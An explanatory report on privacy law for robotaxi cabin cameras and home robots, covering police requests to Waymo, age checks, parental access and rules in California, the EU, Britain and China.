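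Police in San Francisco and Arizona have served Waymo with at least nine search warrants for vehicle footage, according to a Guardian report cited in Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*. This is the only known count specific to Waymo. It is a minimum, because courts often attach gag orders that stop a company from revealing a request. It also doesn't separate cabin footage from street footage.

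Google's figures are no more helpful, because they don't show how many requests concerned robotaxis. The company received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Neuman says this total includes Waymo, but that is worth confirming because Waymo describes itself as independent of Google.

Gizmodo cites a Wired report that Waymo doesn't disclose how often it shares footage. The same article says that Waymo systematically tells the public about requests, which is hard to reconcile with the Wired report, and it gives no example. Gizmodo's claim that police have used robotaxi footage in protest investigations is also doubtful. Neuman found no evidence that police used Waymo video from the 2025 protests in Los Angeles, where demonstrators vandalised the cars.

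Requests for footage are probably rare compared with trips. Waymo reported more than 10 million trips in California alone in its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a January filing with the state's passenger transport regulator. Even 900 requests, a hundred times the known number of warrants, would be only one for every 11,000 of those trips. This comparison is less reassuring for pedestrians, because one request for street footage can expose many people who never booked a ride. Waymo could show how common requests are by publishing yearly totals that separate cabin from street footage and warrants from informal requests. These totals would probably not breach a gag order about a particular case.

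### When Waymo goes to the police itself

Mawakana's promise is about police demands, so it doesn't limit what Waymo shares voluntarily. Waymo's policy lets it disclose information to protect the "rights, property, or safety" of itself, its customers or others, where the law allows. This covers the San Mateo call and would also cover a call about a slashed seat.

Waymo has also broadened its description of how it uses riders' information. By August 2026, its main list of uses included handling "illegal activity", a phrase that in November 2025 had appeared only in the passage for Californians. There is no evidence that the San Mateo case prompted the change.

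It isn't clear what leads Waymo to call the police rather than deal with passengers itself. After the Santa Monica incident it suspended the riders' accounts, according to Yahoudai, who mentions no police involvement. The apparent gun probably explains the different response in San Mateo, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, told Neuman that the San Mateo police's Facebook post might leave passengers wondering what triggers a police response. Waymo could publish a short list of triggers, such as an apparent weapon, an assault or a medical emergency, so that passengers would know whether having a can of beer could also lead to a police call.

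Sometimes the police learn of a danger first and need help before a judge can act, for example if a kidnapper has put a victim in a robotaxi. Federal law lets phone and internet companies hand over customer data without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone is at risk of death or serious injury. It is uncertain whether that law covers cabin video, but Waymo's policy would allow the disclosure on safety grounds. Gizmodo's account of Mawakana's promise includes no exception for emergencies. She may have left it out, since a company would be unlikely to withhold a kidnapped passenger's location while waiting for a court order.

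### What the Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so police usually need a warrant. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court said that a person in a taxi can rely on this protection. A robotaxi passenger may have less protection, because the amendment doesn't restrict private companies. Waymo's staff can look through the company's cameras and tell the police what they see.

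That can change if staff act on behalf of the police. A Waymo employee who sees a gun and phones the police is acting on the company's behalf. If officers then ask the employee to keep watching and report back, a defence lawyer could argue that the employee is now searching for the police. In San Mateo the company gave officers live updates, but it's not known whether the officers had asked for them.

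The main obstacle to Fourth Amendment protection for recordings is the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s. It holds that people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the doctrine to a week of phone location records, partly because a phone creates them automatically when it is in use. Cabin footage also accumulates automatically, but Waymo tells riders that it records them, which makes the footage resemble bank records too. Gizmodo reports that legal scholars consider it unsettled whether the doctrine covers such footage. Mehta notes that riders may legally have consented by clicking through the terms, though that argument is weaker for a friend who never opened the app.

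### Age checks

In most places, Waymo doesn't let anyone under 18 ride without an adult. Checking a customer's age at sign-up wouldn't stop a teenager from borrowing a parent's account, so the company also checks during rides. Motor1 describes a TikTok video in which an agent, speaking over the car's speakers, asked a woman whether she was over 18 and the account holder. She answered yes to both, and the agent thanked her without asking for identification. A Waymo spokesperson told AOL News that the company was still refining the system.

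One commenter on the video said Waymo had checked their age twice when they were 25. Waymo records support calls, so it may keep a young-looking adult's voice on file as well as their face. Teenagers can also get past the checks by lying to the agent. The San Mateo boys were riding without an adult, and none of the reports mentions anyone at Waymo asking their age. While reviewing Waymo's safety plan, California's regulator asked how the company keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars, according to The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026).

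A stricter check could be more intrusive, for example if passengers had to hold an identity card up to the camera. Waymo could instead ask the account holder to unlock the app with a fingerprint or face scan once inside the car, which the phone can verify without sending the company an image. This would stop a teenager from secretly using a parent's account. A parent could still book a ride for the teenager and unlock the app from home, unless the app also checked that the phone was in the car.

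### What a parent can see

Under its policy, Waymo may share "data we collect about you" with the parents of teen account holders, live or after a trip. The policy lists details such as the route, any incidents during the trip and other information related to safety or property, but doesn't mention video. Because the data Waymo collects includes cabin footage, the policy still appears to allow Waymo to show a parent a clip.

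For a teenager, a parent reading "passenger smoked in the vehicle" is very different from a parent watching the video. The policy doesn't define an incident or state whether Waymo tells the teenager what it has shared. Parents have good reasons to want some of this information, especially if their child falls ill or the car stops somewhere unsafe. But a 16-year-old whose friend is drunk might hesitate to call Rider Support if the call could lead to a report to their parents. The friend may have even less say, because the report would go to someone else's parents.

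In San Mateo, the police told the parents. The police's Facebook post read "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" If the boys had been using a teen account, their parents could have followed the route on their phones. Waymo would probably still have called the police because of the apparent gun.

### Recordings from the home

Police and prosecutors already seek recordings from household devices. In an Arkansas murder case, prosecutors obtained a warrant for recordings from a suspect's Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. Amazon contested the warrant, then handed over the recordings in 2017 after the suspect agreed.

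A home robot could record much more than a smart speaker. Police usually need a warrant to search a home for the robot, but they could also demand its recordings from the maker, whose servers may have less constitutional protection than the house. A maker that can read the video on its servers can be forced to produce it, but if the video is end-to-end encrypted, the maker has nothing readable to hand over.

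NEO's remote operators could also face a decision like the one Waymo's staff made in San Mateo. An operator folding laundry through the robot might see an injured child or hear a fight in the next room. 1X's privacy policy doesn't cover NEO's cameras, so owners can't learn from it when an operator would call the police.

Owners can also give the police their own recordings without a warrant. That could help someone prove that a partner attacked them. But a family that accuses its cleaner of theft could choose which clips the police see, while the cleaner has no access to the rest.

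## What do United States rules require?

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so the protection riders have in a Waymo depends partly on the state they are in. In California, the DMV has a privacy rule for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission sets conditions on how robotaxi companies deal with riders. Neither agency regulates home robots, which are covered by general laws on privacy, sound recording and consumer protection.

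### California's passenger privacy rule

The first clause of section 228.28 of the California DMV's regulations gives manufacturers two options for personal information that isn't necessary for the safe operation of the vehicle. A manufacturer can tell passengers in writing what information its automated driving system collects and how it will use it, or it can anonymise the information. Waymo counts as a manufacturer because it installs self-driving technology in other companies' cars.

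The second clause applies only to cars that a manufacturer sells or leases to an "end user". The manufacturer needs the end user's written approval to collect the unnecessary information unless it anonymises that information. Under the third clause, the manufacturer can't deny anyone the use of a car for withholding that approval.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles, a companion set of rules, contains the definitions, which also apply to commercial service. An end user is the registered owner or lessee of the car, other than the manufacturer. If the woman leases a self-driving car from its maker, the maker has to ask her before the driving system collects personal information it doesn't need, and she can refuse and still use the car. When she rides in a Waymo, the company only has to tell her about the collection. The third clause doesn't help her as a passenger, because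 it protects people who withhold approval, and Waymo never has to ask for hers.

The California DMV's original proposal might have given passengers more protection. The agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (March 2017) said that manufacturers would need written approval, without specifying whose, and could not deny the car to anyone who refused. By October, its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017) had limited the approval requirement to owners and lessees. The DMV explained that this would protect owners' privacy and give them a chance to opt in, but it did not explain why passengers shouldn't have the same chance. The October version did improve the disclosure by requiring it to cover how the company would use the information as well as what it collected.

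The California DMV kept this division when it rewrote its rules in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) lists passengers among its examples of end users, but the definition the DMV adopted leaves them out.

The friend has the same right to a disclosure as the woman, because the DMV defines a passenger as any occupant with no role in operating the car. The privacy policy that the woman accepted in the app may not count as a disclosure to the friend. Volvo complained in 2017 that written notice was antiquated, and the DMV replied that manufacturers could choose the method, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). A short notice on a cabin screen would inform everyone in the car who can read it. The cyclist outside has no right to a disclosure, because the rule covers only information that someone could link to an end user or a passenger.

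### What counts as necessary

Much of the rule's effect depends on the phrase "necessary for the safe operation of the vehicle", which the DMV uses in both the privacy rule and the definition of personal information. Information is personal only if it is retrieved from the car, isn't necessary for safe operation, and could reasonably be linked to an end user or a passenger. If cabin video is necessary for safe operation, it isn't personal information under these rules, even if it clearly shows the woman's face, and Waymo would not have to disclose or anonymise it.

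A robotaxi can complete a trip without a cabin camera, but a company could argue that safe operation includes noticing that a passenger has collapsed. That argument would justify watching the cabin during the ride, but would hardly justify storing the video afterwards or training a model on it.

Robert Peterson, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the California DMV in 2017 that the phrase had "no workable meaning" and was too narrow. He wanted manufacturers to be free to collect information that helps improve the safety of self-driving cars. The agency kept the phrase, replying that it matched the wording of the state's Vehicle Code. This exchange is some evidence for a strict reading, because Peterson would have had little reason to ask for the change if data for improving future cars already counted as necessary.

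The disclosure clause may also leave out cabin cameras. It covers what is collected by the "automated driving system", which the California DMV defines as the hardware and software that can perform the whole task of driving. A company could argue that a cabin camera isn't part of that system and so doesn't have to be disclosed. In March 2017 the DMV said it wanted the rule to protect the privacy of people who use autonomous vehicles, which favours including the camera. But when it explained the gap in existing law, it mentioned records of when people use a vehicle and the places they commonly go, not video of them inside it.

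The agency also doesn't define "anonymize". Under its own test, information is still personal if a company could reasonably link it to a passenger, so blurring faces or replacing trip numbers with codes probably isn't enough if the company can still match clips to trips.

### Too weak, or the wrong tool

Before the DMV had drafted the rule, John Simpson argued in *DMV’s Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Must Protect Users’ Privacy*, from the California advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, that driverless cars should collect only the data they need to operate and keep it only as long as operation requires. Companies would need a consumer's explicit opt-in to use the data for anything else, such as marketing. Simpson also said that companies should have to explain how they would use the data, calling a bare list of what they gather "woefully inadequate".

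The DMV's rule meets the last of these demands but falls well short of the others. It doesn't limit how long a company keeps the data, and it requires an opt-in only from owners and lessees. Simpson wrote mainly about Google's advertising business and users' movements, not cabin cameras, but an opt-in for every use beyond driving would have covered training on cabin footage.

TechFreedom, a technology policy group in Washington, criticized the March 2017 draft from the other side. Its president, Berin Szóka, said California's basic mistake was to write a special privacy rule for autonomous vehicles. Szóka preferred the approach of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, which infers consent to uses that customers would expect. Szóka also warned that insurers couldn't process claims if people had to opt in to sharing the necessary information, and compared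 the requirement to making customers read every page of a car's manual before buying.

The insurance objection is weaker against the final rule, at least for robotaxis, because passengers don't have to opt in. Szóka's point about expectations is more useful. Most riders would expect a company to save video after an assault, so asking them to approve that in advance would achieve little. It is much less clear that they expect a contractor to label a clip of them for training.

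Professor Peterson warned that a ride-hailing company that buys self-driving cars for its own fleet would be the end user, and could in effect approve the collection of its passengers' information. The DMV answered that a manufacturer must still either inform passengers or anonymise the data. It didn't dispute that the fleet owner's approval would satisfy the second clause.

### Calls with remote staff

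The DMV's new rules leave the California Public Utilities Commission's requirements for robotaxis unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). One of those requirements, that companies record passengers, comes from the commission's *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018), which let companies offer free rides in driverless cars. As revised for the commissioners' vote on 31 May 2018, the decision required companies to record all communications between passengers and remote operators, keep the recordings for one year and hand them over if the commission asked.

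Waymo, Cruise, Zoox, Lyft and an Uber subsidiary were among those that objected to reporting these conversations, which they considered private. The commission agreed that privacy mattered but thought the recordings could help it investigate an incident. It let companies claim confidentiality for any recordings they submitted.

This requirement gives companies a legal reason to record support calls. It doesn't mention video, so it can't justify filming a whole ride. One year is a minimum, so a company could keep a call longer. The commission wrote the requirement for free pilot rides, and the period for today's paid trips may differ. One year is still the most definite retention period connected with cabin recordings, because the operators don't say how many days they keep them.

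The commission did require each company, before a pilot ride, to tell the passenger that the car was driverless, show them a photograph of it and get their explicit agreement in writing or electronically. Companies could use a similar screen to ask for consent to cabin recording, at least from the person booking.

Companies also had to report the number of passengers on every pilot trip. Such requirements give companies another reason to monitor the cabin, although a seat sensor can count people without a camera.

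### Passengers under 18

The California Public Utilities Commission also required each pilot company to have a plan for ensuring that only adults could charter its cars. Read literally, this limited only who could book, so a parent might have argued that they could book a ride for a 15-year-old. The commission's staff have since treated minors riding alone as the concern.

The commission has not yet decided whether to let minors ride alone. The ban protects children from being stranded without an adult, but it is also why Waymo checks riders' ages. If teenagers could ride alone, Waymo would no longer need to question a 17-year-old, but it would still have to identify younger children and would film more minors who have no adult with them. If the commission allows minors to ride alone, it could set conditions, such as a short retention period for footage of minors or a rule that parents receive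 trip details but not video.

### The California Consumer Privacy Act

California passed its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in June 2018, after the DMV had explained its own privacy rule early that year. Voters strengthened the act in 2020. It protects California residents whether or not they have an account, so the friend has rights against Waymo if she lives in the state.

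The Act requires a company to tell people what categories of personal information it collects, why, and how long it intends to keep each category. If the company can't give a period, it may give the criteria it uses to decide, which helps explain how a policy can omit specific retention periods. The Act also prohibits keeping information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the stated purpose. Waymo's policy makes a similar promise.

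The best-known right is to stop a company from selling or sharing personal information. The Act defines "sharing" narrowly, as giving the information to another company for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses. Waymo's "do not sell or share" switch follows this definition, so it doesn't cover training. Copying a clip from Waymo's support archive into a training set is neither selling nor sharing, and sending the clip to a labelling firm under contract to Waymo probably isn't either.

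The Act's limits on purpose are a better basis for objecting to training. A company may use information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to its original purpose for collecting it, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context. Under the state's regulations, that test takes into account what the person would reasonably expect, and a use that fails it requires the person's consent. A rider could argue that people don't expect a company to train on video it recorded for their safety.

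Waymo can reasonably answer that it discloses product improvement as a purpose, and that the Act lists improving a service and internal research as business purposes. There is no well-known ruling on how the test applies to cabin footage. Training a model to detect lost phones would probably be easier to defend than training one to generate realistic video of passengers, because riders benefit directly from getting their phones back.

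Riders can also ask a company to delete information it collected from them. The Act makes exceptions, including one for internal uses that match the person's reasonable expectations, so the same dispute would arise over clips in a training set. A rider whose request is refused cannot sue under the Act, which lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rest.

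The Act also applies to home robots if the maker is large enough. One threshold is annual revenue of just over $26 million, which 1X would pass by selling about 1,300 NEOs at $20,000 each. The cleaner recorded by a family's NEO would then have the right to request her data from 1X but not from the family, because the Act regulates businesses, not households.

### Sound

Companies treat sound more cautiously than pictures, probably in part because of recording law. Under federal law, a recording is usually legal if one person in the conversation consents. California requires everyone's consent before anyone records a confidential conversation or uses a device to eavesdrop on it. Under the California law, a person can sue a company that unlawfully records their conversation for $5,000 per violation, without proving a financial loss. The law doesn't cover silent video.

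A conversation isn't confidential if the people in it should reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. A clear announcement at the start of a support call therefore largely serves as consent, for the friend as well as for the woman. An announcement the friend can't hear, or a line in a policy she has never opened, is much less adequate. Zoox's staff can listen live as needed, so it is especially important that every passenger knows this. Tesla relies on riders who opt in to sound collection to confirm that the other occupants consent, but if a rider forgets to ask, the friend still hasn't consented.

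The law is harder to satisfy in a home. If a neighbour confides in the family while a 1X operator listens through NEO, the family's approval of the session isn't enough in California. The neighbour has to agree, or at least know that someone may be listening. NEO's ear lights change colour during a session, but a visitor new to the robot won't know what the colour means.

### Faces and voices

Illinois has the strictest well-known law on biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints. Before collecting them, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In a 2019 case about a 14-year-old's thumbprint at a theme park,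 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

Ordinary video and sound recordings don't come under the Act until software measures someone's face or voice. Waymo denies identifying passengers this way. If it did so in Illinois, it would need a written release from the friend as well as the account holder. It is less clear whether the Act covers software that only estimates whether a passenger looks under 18, because that could depend on whether the software measures the face.

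Sony's robot dog, Aibo, uses a camera to recognise the people it lives with, and Sony doesn't sell it to Illinois residents, citing state regulations. A humanoid that learned to tell family members apart by their faces would raise the same problem with every visitor. Its maker could try to avoid this by having it recognise only people who had signed up, but the robot might still have to scan a stranger's face to check whether they had.

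Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, but only its attorney general can sue. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over facial recognition on Facebook.

### Federal consumer enforcement

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any state. In 2023 it accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using the videos to train algorithms without consent. One employee had viewed thousands of recordings from female customers' cameras, including some in bedrooms and bathrooms. According to the FTC, Ring relied on terms that allowed it to use recordings to improve and develop products, and put those terms where customers were unlikely to notice them.

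Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the videos it had unlawfully reviewed, along with the models and algorithms it had derived from them. The order resembled the earlier one against Everalbum, the photo app, but Ring's case is closer to that of a home robot. If 1X trained on recordings from operator sessions and mentioned it only in general terms about improvement, the FTC could make much the same complaint. The comparison is weaker for robotaxis, since a car cabin is less private than a bedroom and Waymo has publicly confirmed that it trains on cabin data. Because Ring settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right.

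The agency's case against General Motors involved data from cars, though not from cameras. In January 2025 it alleged that the company and its OnStar subsidiary had collected drivers' precise locations, sometimes every three seconds, and sold location and driving data without properly informed consent. The settlement barred GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and required it to get drivers' express consent before collecting most data from their cars. Insurers had received data that many drivers didn't know they were providing and could use it to set prices, whereas TechFreedom had worried that an opt-in would keep data from insurers who needed it.

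These cases support Szóka's view that the FTC can protect privacy without a special rule for each product. They also show that enforcement can come years after the harm. The Ring employee viewed the videos in 2017, and the settlement came six years later. A rule like the DMV's can require a disclosure before the first passenger gets in.

### Bills in 2026

No prominent bill from 2026 deals directly with cabin footage, although one could easily have been missed among fifty state legislatures. The closest is a California bill that would require remote assistants for the state's robotaxis to work in the United States. As a side effect, any cabin images the assistants see would stay in the country. In 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission rejected a request from San Francisco's transport agencies and airport to require remote operators to be in California, reasoning that it would have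 jurisdiction over the cars wherever the operators sat.

The California DMV's April rules may reveal more about what remote staff can see. A company applying to deploy driverless cars must now describe the data it shares with its remote assistants, and the DMV gives camera feeds as an example. The agency could learn whether Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can see inside a car in San Francisco, but this requirement doesn't oblige Waymo to tell passengers.

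## What do rules in Europe, Britain and China require?

In California, Waymo can satisfy much of the law by telling passengers what it does with their data. In the European Union, a company that films the woman and her friend also needs a legal ground for each use of the video. The same is true in Britain, which has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. China has written rules specifically for data from cars.

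The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but with a licensed driver in every car. Waymo has already published its legal grounds for Europe, though, which show what it thinks the law allows.

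### Waymo's grounds for using footage

The GDPR lets a company use the data it needs to fulfill a contract with a customer. Waymo relies on this ground for names, billing details and trip locations, but not for its cameras and microphones. Even where it lists fulfilling a trip as a reason for using camera data, it relies on legal obligations and its own legitimate interests. This helps passengers, because people can object to uses based on legitimate interests but not to uses that a contract requires.

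Camera and microphone data appear in four entries of Waymo's European list, and three of them could cover training. For research and product development, Waymo asks for consent only "where legally required". For providing, maintaining and improving its products, it relies on legal obligations and legitimate interests. For mapping roads and testing and improving its vehicles, it relies on legitimate interests alone. Training a model to recognise spilled drinks could fall under any of the three, but only the first mentions consent. The list also doesn't separate cabin cameras from outside ones, so the mapping entry covers footage of the back seat if read literally.

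The fourth entry covers complaints, disputes, abuse and illegal activity. Waymo relies on legitimate interests here too, but on consent when it uses microphone recordings. National laws on recording speech may explain the difference. In Germany, for example, recording someone's private speech without permission is a crime. If the woman disputes a cleaning fee and withdraws her consent, Waymo would have to stop using the sound for that purpose but could keep using the video. Waymo doesn't say in the list whether it also needs the friend's consent when the recording includes both their voices.

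### The balancing test and the right to object

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to meet a three-part test, according to *What is the recognised legitimate interest basis?*, guidance from Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The company has to identify its purpose, check what it needs to do to achieve it, and then weigh its interests against people's rights.

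Suppose Waymo wants to train a model to find phones left on seats. The purpose is reasonable and benefits riders. Necessity is harder to show, because the company could film volunteers in its own cars or blur passengers' faces first. The balance would also depend on what the clips show. A picture of an empty seat after the ride hardly affects anyone, but a clip of the friend crying on the way home could embarrass her even if the model only learns to find phones.

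Waymo says it has carried out a balancing test wherever it relies on legitimate interests, and that people can ask for more information about it. A rider who wants to know how Waymo justifies training could start by asking for that test. Regulators usually check these tests only after a complaint or during an investigation.

In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training AI models. This depends on the same three-part test, including whether people could reasonably expect the use. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on adults' public posts without asking for consent. The ruling helps Waymo only a little, because the people in that case had published their posts and could object before training began, while passengers don't publish anything by riding in a taxi.

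The right to object lets a person ask a company to stop using their data on the basis of legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. The woman could object to Waymo training on the clip, but Waymo could still keep it to settle a dispute. Her friend has the same right, but would have to tell Waymo which trip she was on because the booking isn't in her name.

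The cyclist would have more trouble. People in Britain who think Waymo's outside cameras filmed them can use a form to ask for a copy of the footage or for its erasure. To find the footage, Waymo needs the precise place, date and time, which few people would note down when a car passes. It answers requests for a copy with about 30 seconds of blurred video. The blurring protects everyone else in the street, but the cyclist may not learn how clearly they appear in the original.

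### Moving footage to a new purpose

Purpose limitation means that a company may not use data for something incompatible with the reason it gave when collecting it. Under the GDPR, whether a new purpose is compatible depends on its link to the old one, the setting in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Blurring faces before training would therefore strengthen a company's case that training is compatible. A company that names training as a purpose from the start doesn't need to show compatibility.

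The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) describe a stricter rule that might apply. It comes from the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners on websites. A company needs a person's consent before it stores or reads information on their device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for an online service they asked for or only serves to transmit a communication. The board counts a connected car as such a device, like a computer or a smart TV.

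When this rule applies, the company can't use the compatibility test to justify a new purpose. It needs fresh consent or a specific law that permits the change. In the board's example, a company that collects data about a car's condition for maintenance may not pass it to an insurer to profile drivers unless the driver agrees. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company could not move a safety clip into a training set without the passenger's consent.

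But a robotaxi may not count as the passenger's device. The directive protects the equipment of a "subscriber or user", and Waymo could argue that the car is its own equipment and the woman only rides in it. She could answer that the board describes a vehicle as a terminal that different people may use. The guidelines don't settle this, because the board left the special problems of shared transport out of their scope, though it expects many of the principles to apply there. Waymo's argument seems stronger for a camera it installed in its own car. If that argument is wrong, the words "where legally required" in its policy would cover most training on cabin footage.

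The rule fits a home robot much better. If a family in Berlin owned a NEO, the robot would be their equipment, like their laptop. 1X could read the video it needs for a laundry session the owner requested, but would need the owner's consent to take the same video for training. The directive doesn't require the cleaner's consent, so her protection would have to come from the GDPR.

### What European regulators recommend

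The board's guidelines aren't law, but they show what national regulators are likely to expect. Under the guidelines, companies should process data inside the car wherever possible and by default handle only the data the car strictly needs to function. People should be able to turn each additional use of their data on or off.

Some of this advice would change what Waymo tells its riders. The European Data Protection Board wants companies to begin a notice with anything that might surprise people and with the recipients of the data, normally by name. Most passengers would probably be surprised if a contractor labelled video recorded in the back seat, and Waymo doesn't name its contractors.

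According to the board's guidelines, answering possible police requests isn't by itself a legitimate purpose for holding personal data. A robotaxi company therefore couldn't keep footage of uneventful rides in case the police ask for it later, though it could hand over footage it had kept for another valid reason. The board also warns that machine-learning features that need a lot of data over a long period may lead to excessive collection.

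EU law is more definite about drivers. Since July 2026, all new cars in the EU have needed a camera that watches the driver (Poultney, 2026, *All new cars in the EU now require a camera*). Rhein-Zeitung's *Datenschützer geben Entwarnung bei Kameras im Auto* (2026) reports that data protection officials see no general breach of privacy law in this monitoring. This is probably because the EU's vehicle safety regulation requires these systems to work in a closed loop. They may not record continuously or share data with third parties, and they must delete data immediately after processing.

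No equivalent rule protects a robotaxi's passengers, so a driver's face has firmer protection in an ordinary new car than the friend's face would have in a Waymo. Investigating an assault requires stored video, while warning a driver about distraction does not. But an alert about a forgotten bag could also work in a closed loop.

### Britain's separate ground for crime

Britain added a seventh lawful ground for using personal data, the "recognised legitimate interest", which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It covers five purposes that Parliament has already judged to be in the public interest: preventing or investigating crime, handling emergencies, protecting vulnerable people, national security and defence, and answering certain requests from public bodies. A company using this ground doesn't have to weigh its interests against those of the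 people affected. Waymo relies on it in Britain when it needs personal data to prevent, detect or investigate a crime.

If the two San Mateo teenagers had been riding in London and Waymo's staff had seen what looked like a gun, the company could have shown the police live video without first weighing the boys' privacy. In the EU it would have had to weigh their privacy first, although an apparent gun would nearly always justify sharing the video. The EDPB's guidelines are also stricter about data that reveals crimes, which companies generally may not process outside the car. The board's example is speeding, so it's unclear how far this would apply to a camera in the cabin.

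Under the British ground, using the data must still be a targeted and proportionate way to deal with crime, not just a useful one. In ICO's *Crime condition*, a shop owner obscures the other customers in a video of a shoplifter before giving it to the police. If the woman were a suspect and her friend weren't, Waymo should probably obscure the friend. When police ask for information, a company should share only the minimum they need, and it can ask them to explain a request that seems excessive. People can still object to the use of their data.

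It is less certain whether the crime ground would let a company use software to analyse every passenger's behaviour. The ICO gives the example of an insurer that screens new claims for signs of fraud, so routine screening isn't ruled out. But the insurer looks for particular warning signs in claims that people have chosen to submit. Analysing all passengers' gestures to catch a few offenders would be much harder to call targeted. Training a general model isn't one of the five purposes, though the government can add purposes if Parliament approves.

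Southampton's council required the city's taxis to record pictures and sound continuously. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, ordered it to stop the constant sound recording, and a tribunal upheld the order in 2013. The case came under an older law and concerned a public authority, but it suggests that a robotaxi company would need a very good reason to leave its microphones on for a whole trip.

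London could also set privacy terms before driverless services begin. A company needs a national permit, which officials can grant with conditions, and Transport for London (TfL) has to consent. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, explains that TfL would have six weeks to decide after a formal request, and that if it doesn't reply, it is treated as having consented. Any negotiation therefore has to happen before the request. The guidance suggests topics to discuss, such as opening hours and parking, but doesn't include cabin cameras. Permit holders must, however, report on how they safeguard passengers.

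That duty could lead to more filming. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard no convincing plans for helping passengers who suffer an assault, a medical emergency or coercion, and the obvious response would be for companies to install cameras that staff can watch. The committee wants TfL to require clear plans for both passenger safety and data sharing. When reviewing those plans, TfL could ask who can open the live feed and when the company deletes the video. TfL had time to do this, since no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London by early September, according to Popa.

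### Software that reads faces and moods

The EU's AI Act adds limits on what software may infer from footage. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans using biometric data, such as facial measurements, to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace covers safety drivers like those in Wayve's cars, if the car operates in the EU, but not passengers. A company could still check whether a driver was tired, because fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the Act.

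From August 2026 the EU's AI Act requires companies that use emotion recognition on passengers to tell them, unless the law permits the system for detecting crime. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so it would cover software that judges from a passenger's face that he is about to attack someone. It probably wouldn't cover software that notices a passenger has slumped over, because that is a physical state. Emotion recognition is also in the Act's high-risk category, which brings heavier duties such as testing and human oversight. Those duties were originally due in August 2026 too, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

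The GDPR restricts identifying people by their face or voice more strictly than filming them, and usually requires their explicit consent to be identified this way. European regulators recommend in their guidelines on vehicles that a car that recognises people store the face or voice template in the car, encrypted, and offer an alternative such as a code. They wrote this for owners unlocking their cars, but a robotaxi that checked riders' faces would raise the same issues.

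### Filming at home

Under its household exemption, the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so families don't need a privacy notice for their holiday photographs. Similarly, a parent who looks through NEO's clips on a phone doesn't need a legal ground, and doesn't have to answer the cleaner's request for a copy.

The household exemption doesn't cover the robot's maker. The European Data Protection Board points out that the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing when they handle the data themselves. If a 1X operator watched the family's kitchen, or the company trained a model on the video, 1X would need a lawful ground for processing the data of everyone filmed. A neighbour who came for coffee could ask 1X for a copy of the footage or object to its use in training, but she would have no such rights against the family.

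1X would also struggle more than Waymo with the balancing test. People behave more freely in a kitchen than in a taxi, children are often in view, and a visitor has no reason to expect that the footage will leave the house. The test would be easier to pass if the robot blurred visitors before sending any footage.

If the robot processes everything itself and sends no data out, its maker may not be responsible for any data. Strangers working remotely are then less likely to see or hear the neighbour, but she also has nobody to ask for a copy of the recording. A controlling partner who uses the robot to watch someone at home could also fall within the exemption, and the victim would then have to rely on other laws, such as those against harassment.

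Courts read the exemption narrowly. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice decided that a Czech man's home security camera wasn't exempt, because it also filmed the public footpath outside. A robot that carried rubbish to the kerb with its cameras recording would raise the same question. A family that posted a clip of a visitor on a public website would also fall outside the exemption. Whether it covers filming a paid cleaner is less clear, because an exempt activity must have no connection with professional or commercial life, and the family's home is also the cleaner's workplace.

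### China's rules for car data

China's internet regulator and four ministries issued trial rules on car data that took effect in October 2021. The rules protect passengers and people outside the car as well as drivers and owners. They encourage companies to process data inside the car unless they really need to send it out, to leave collection off by default at the start of each drive, to use cameras with no more resolution or coverage than the function requires, and to remove identifying details where possible.

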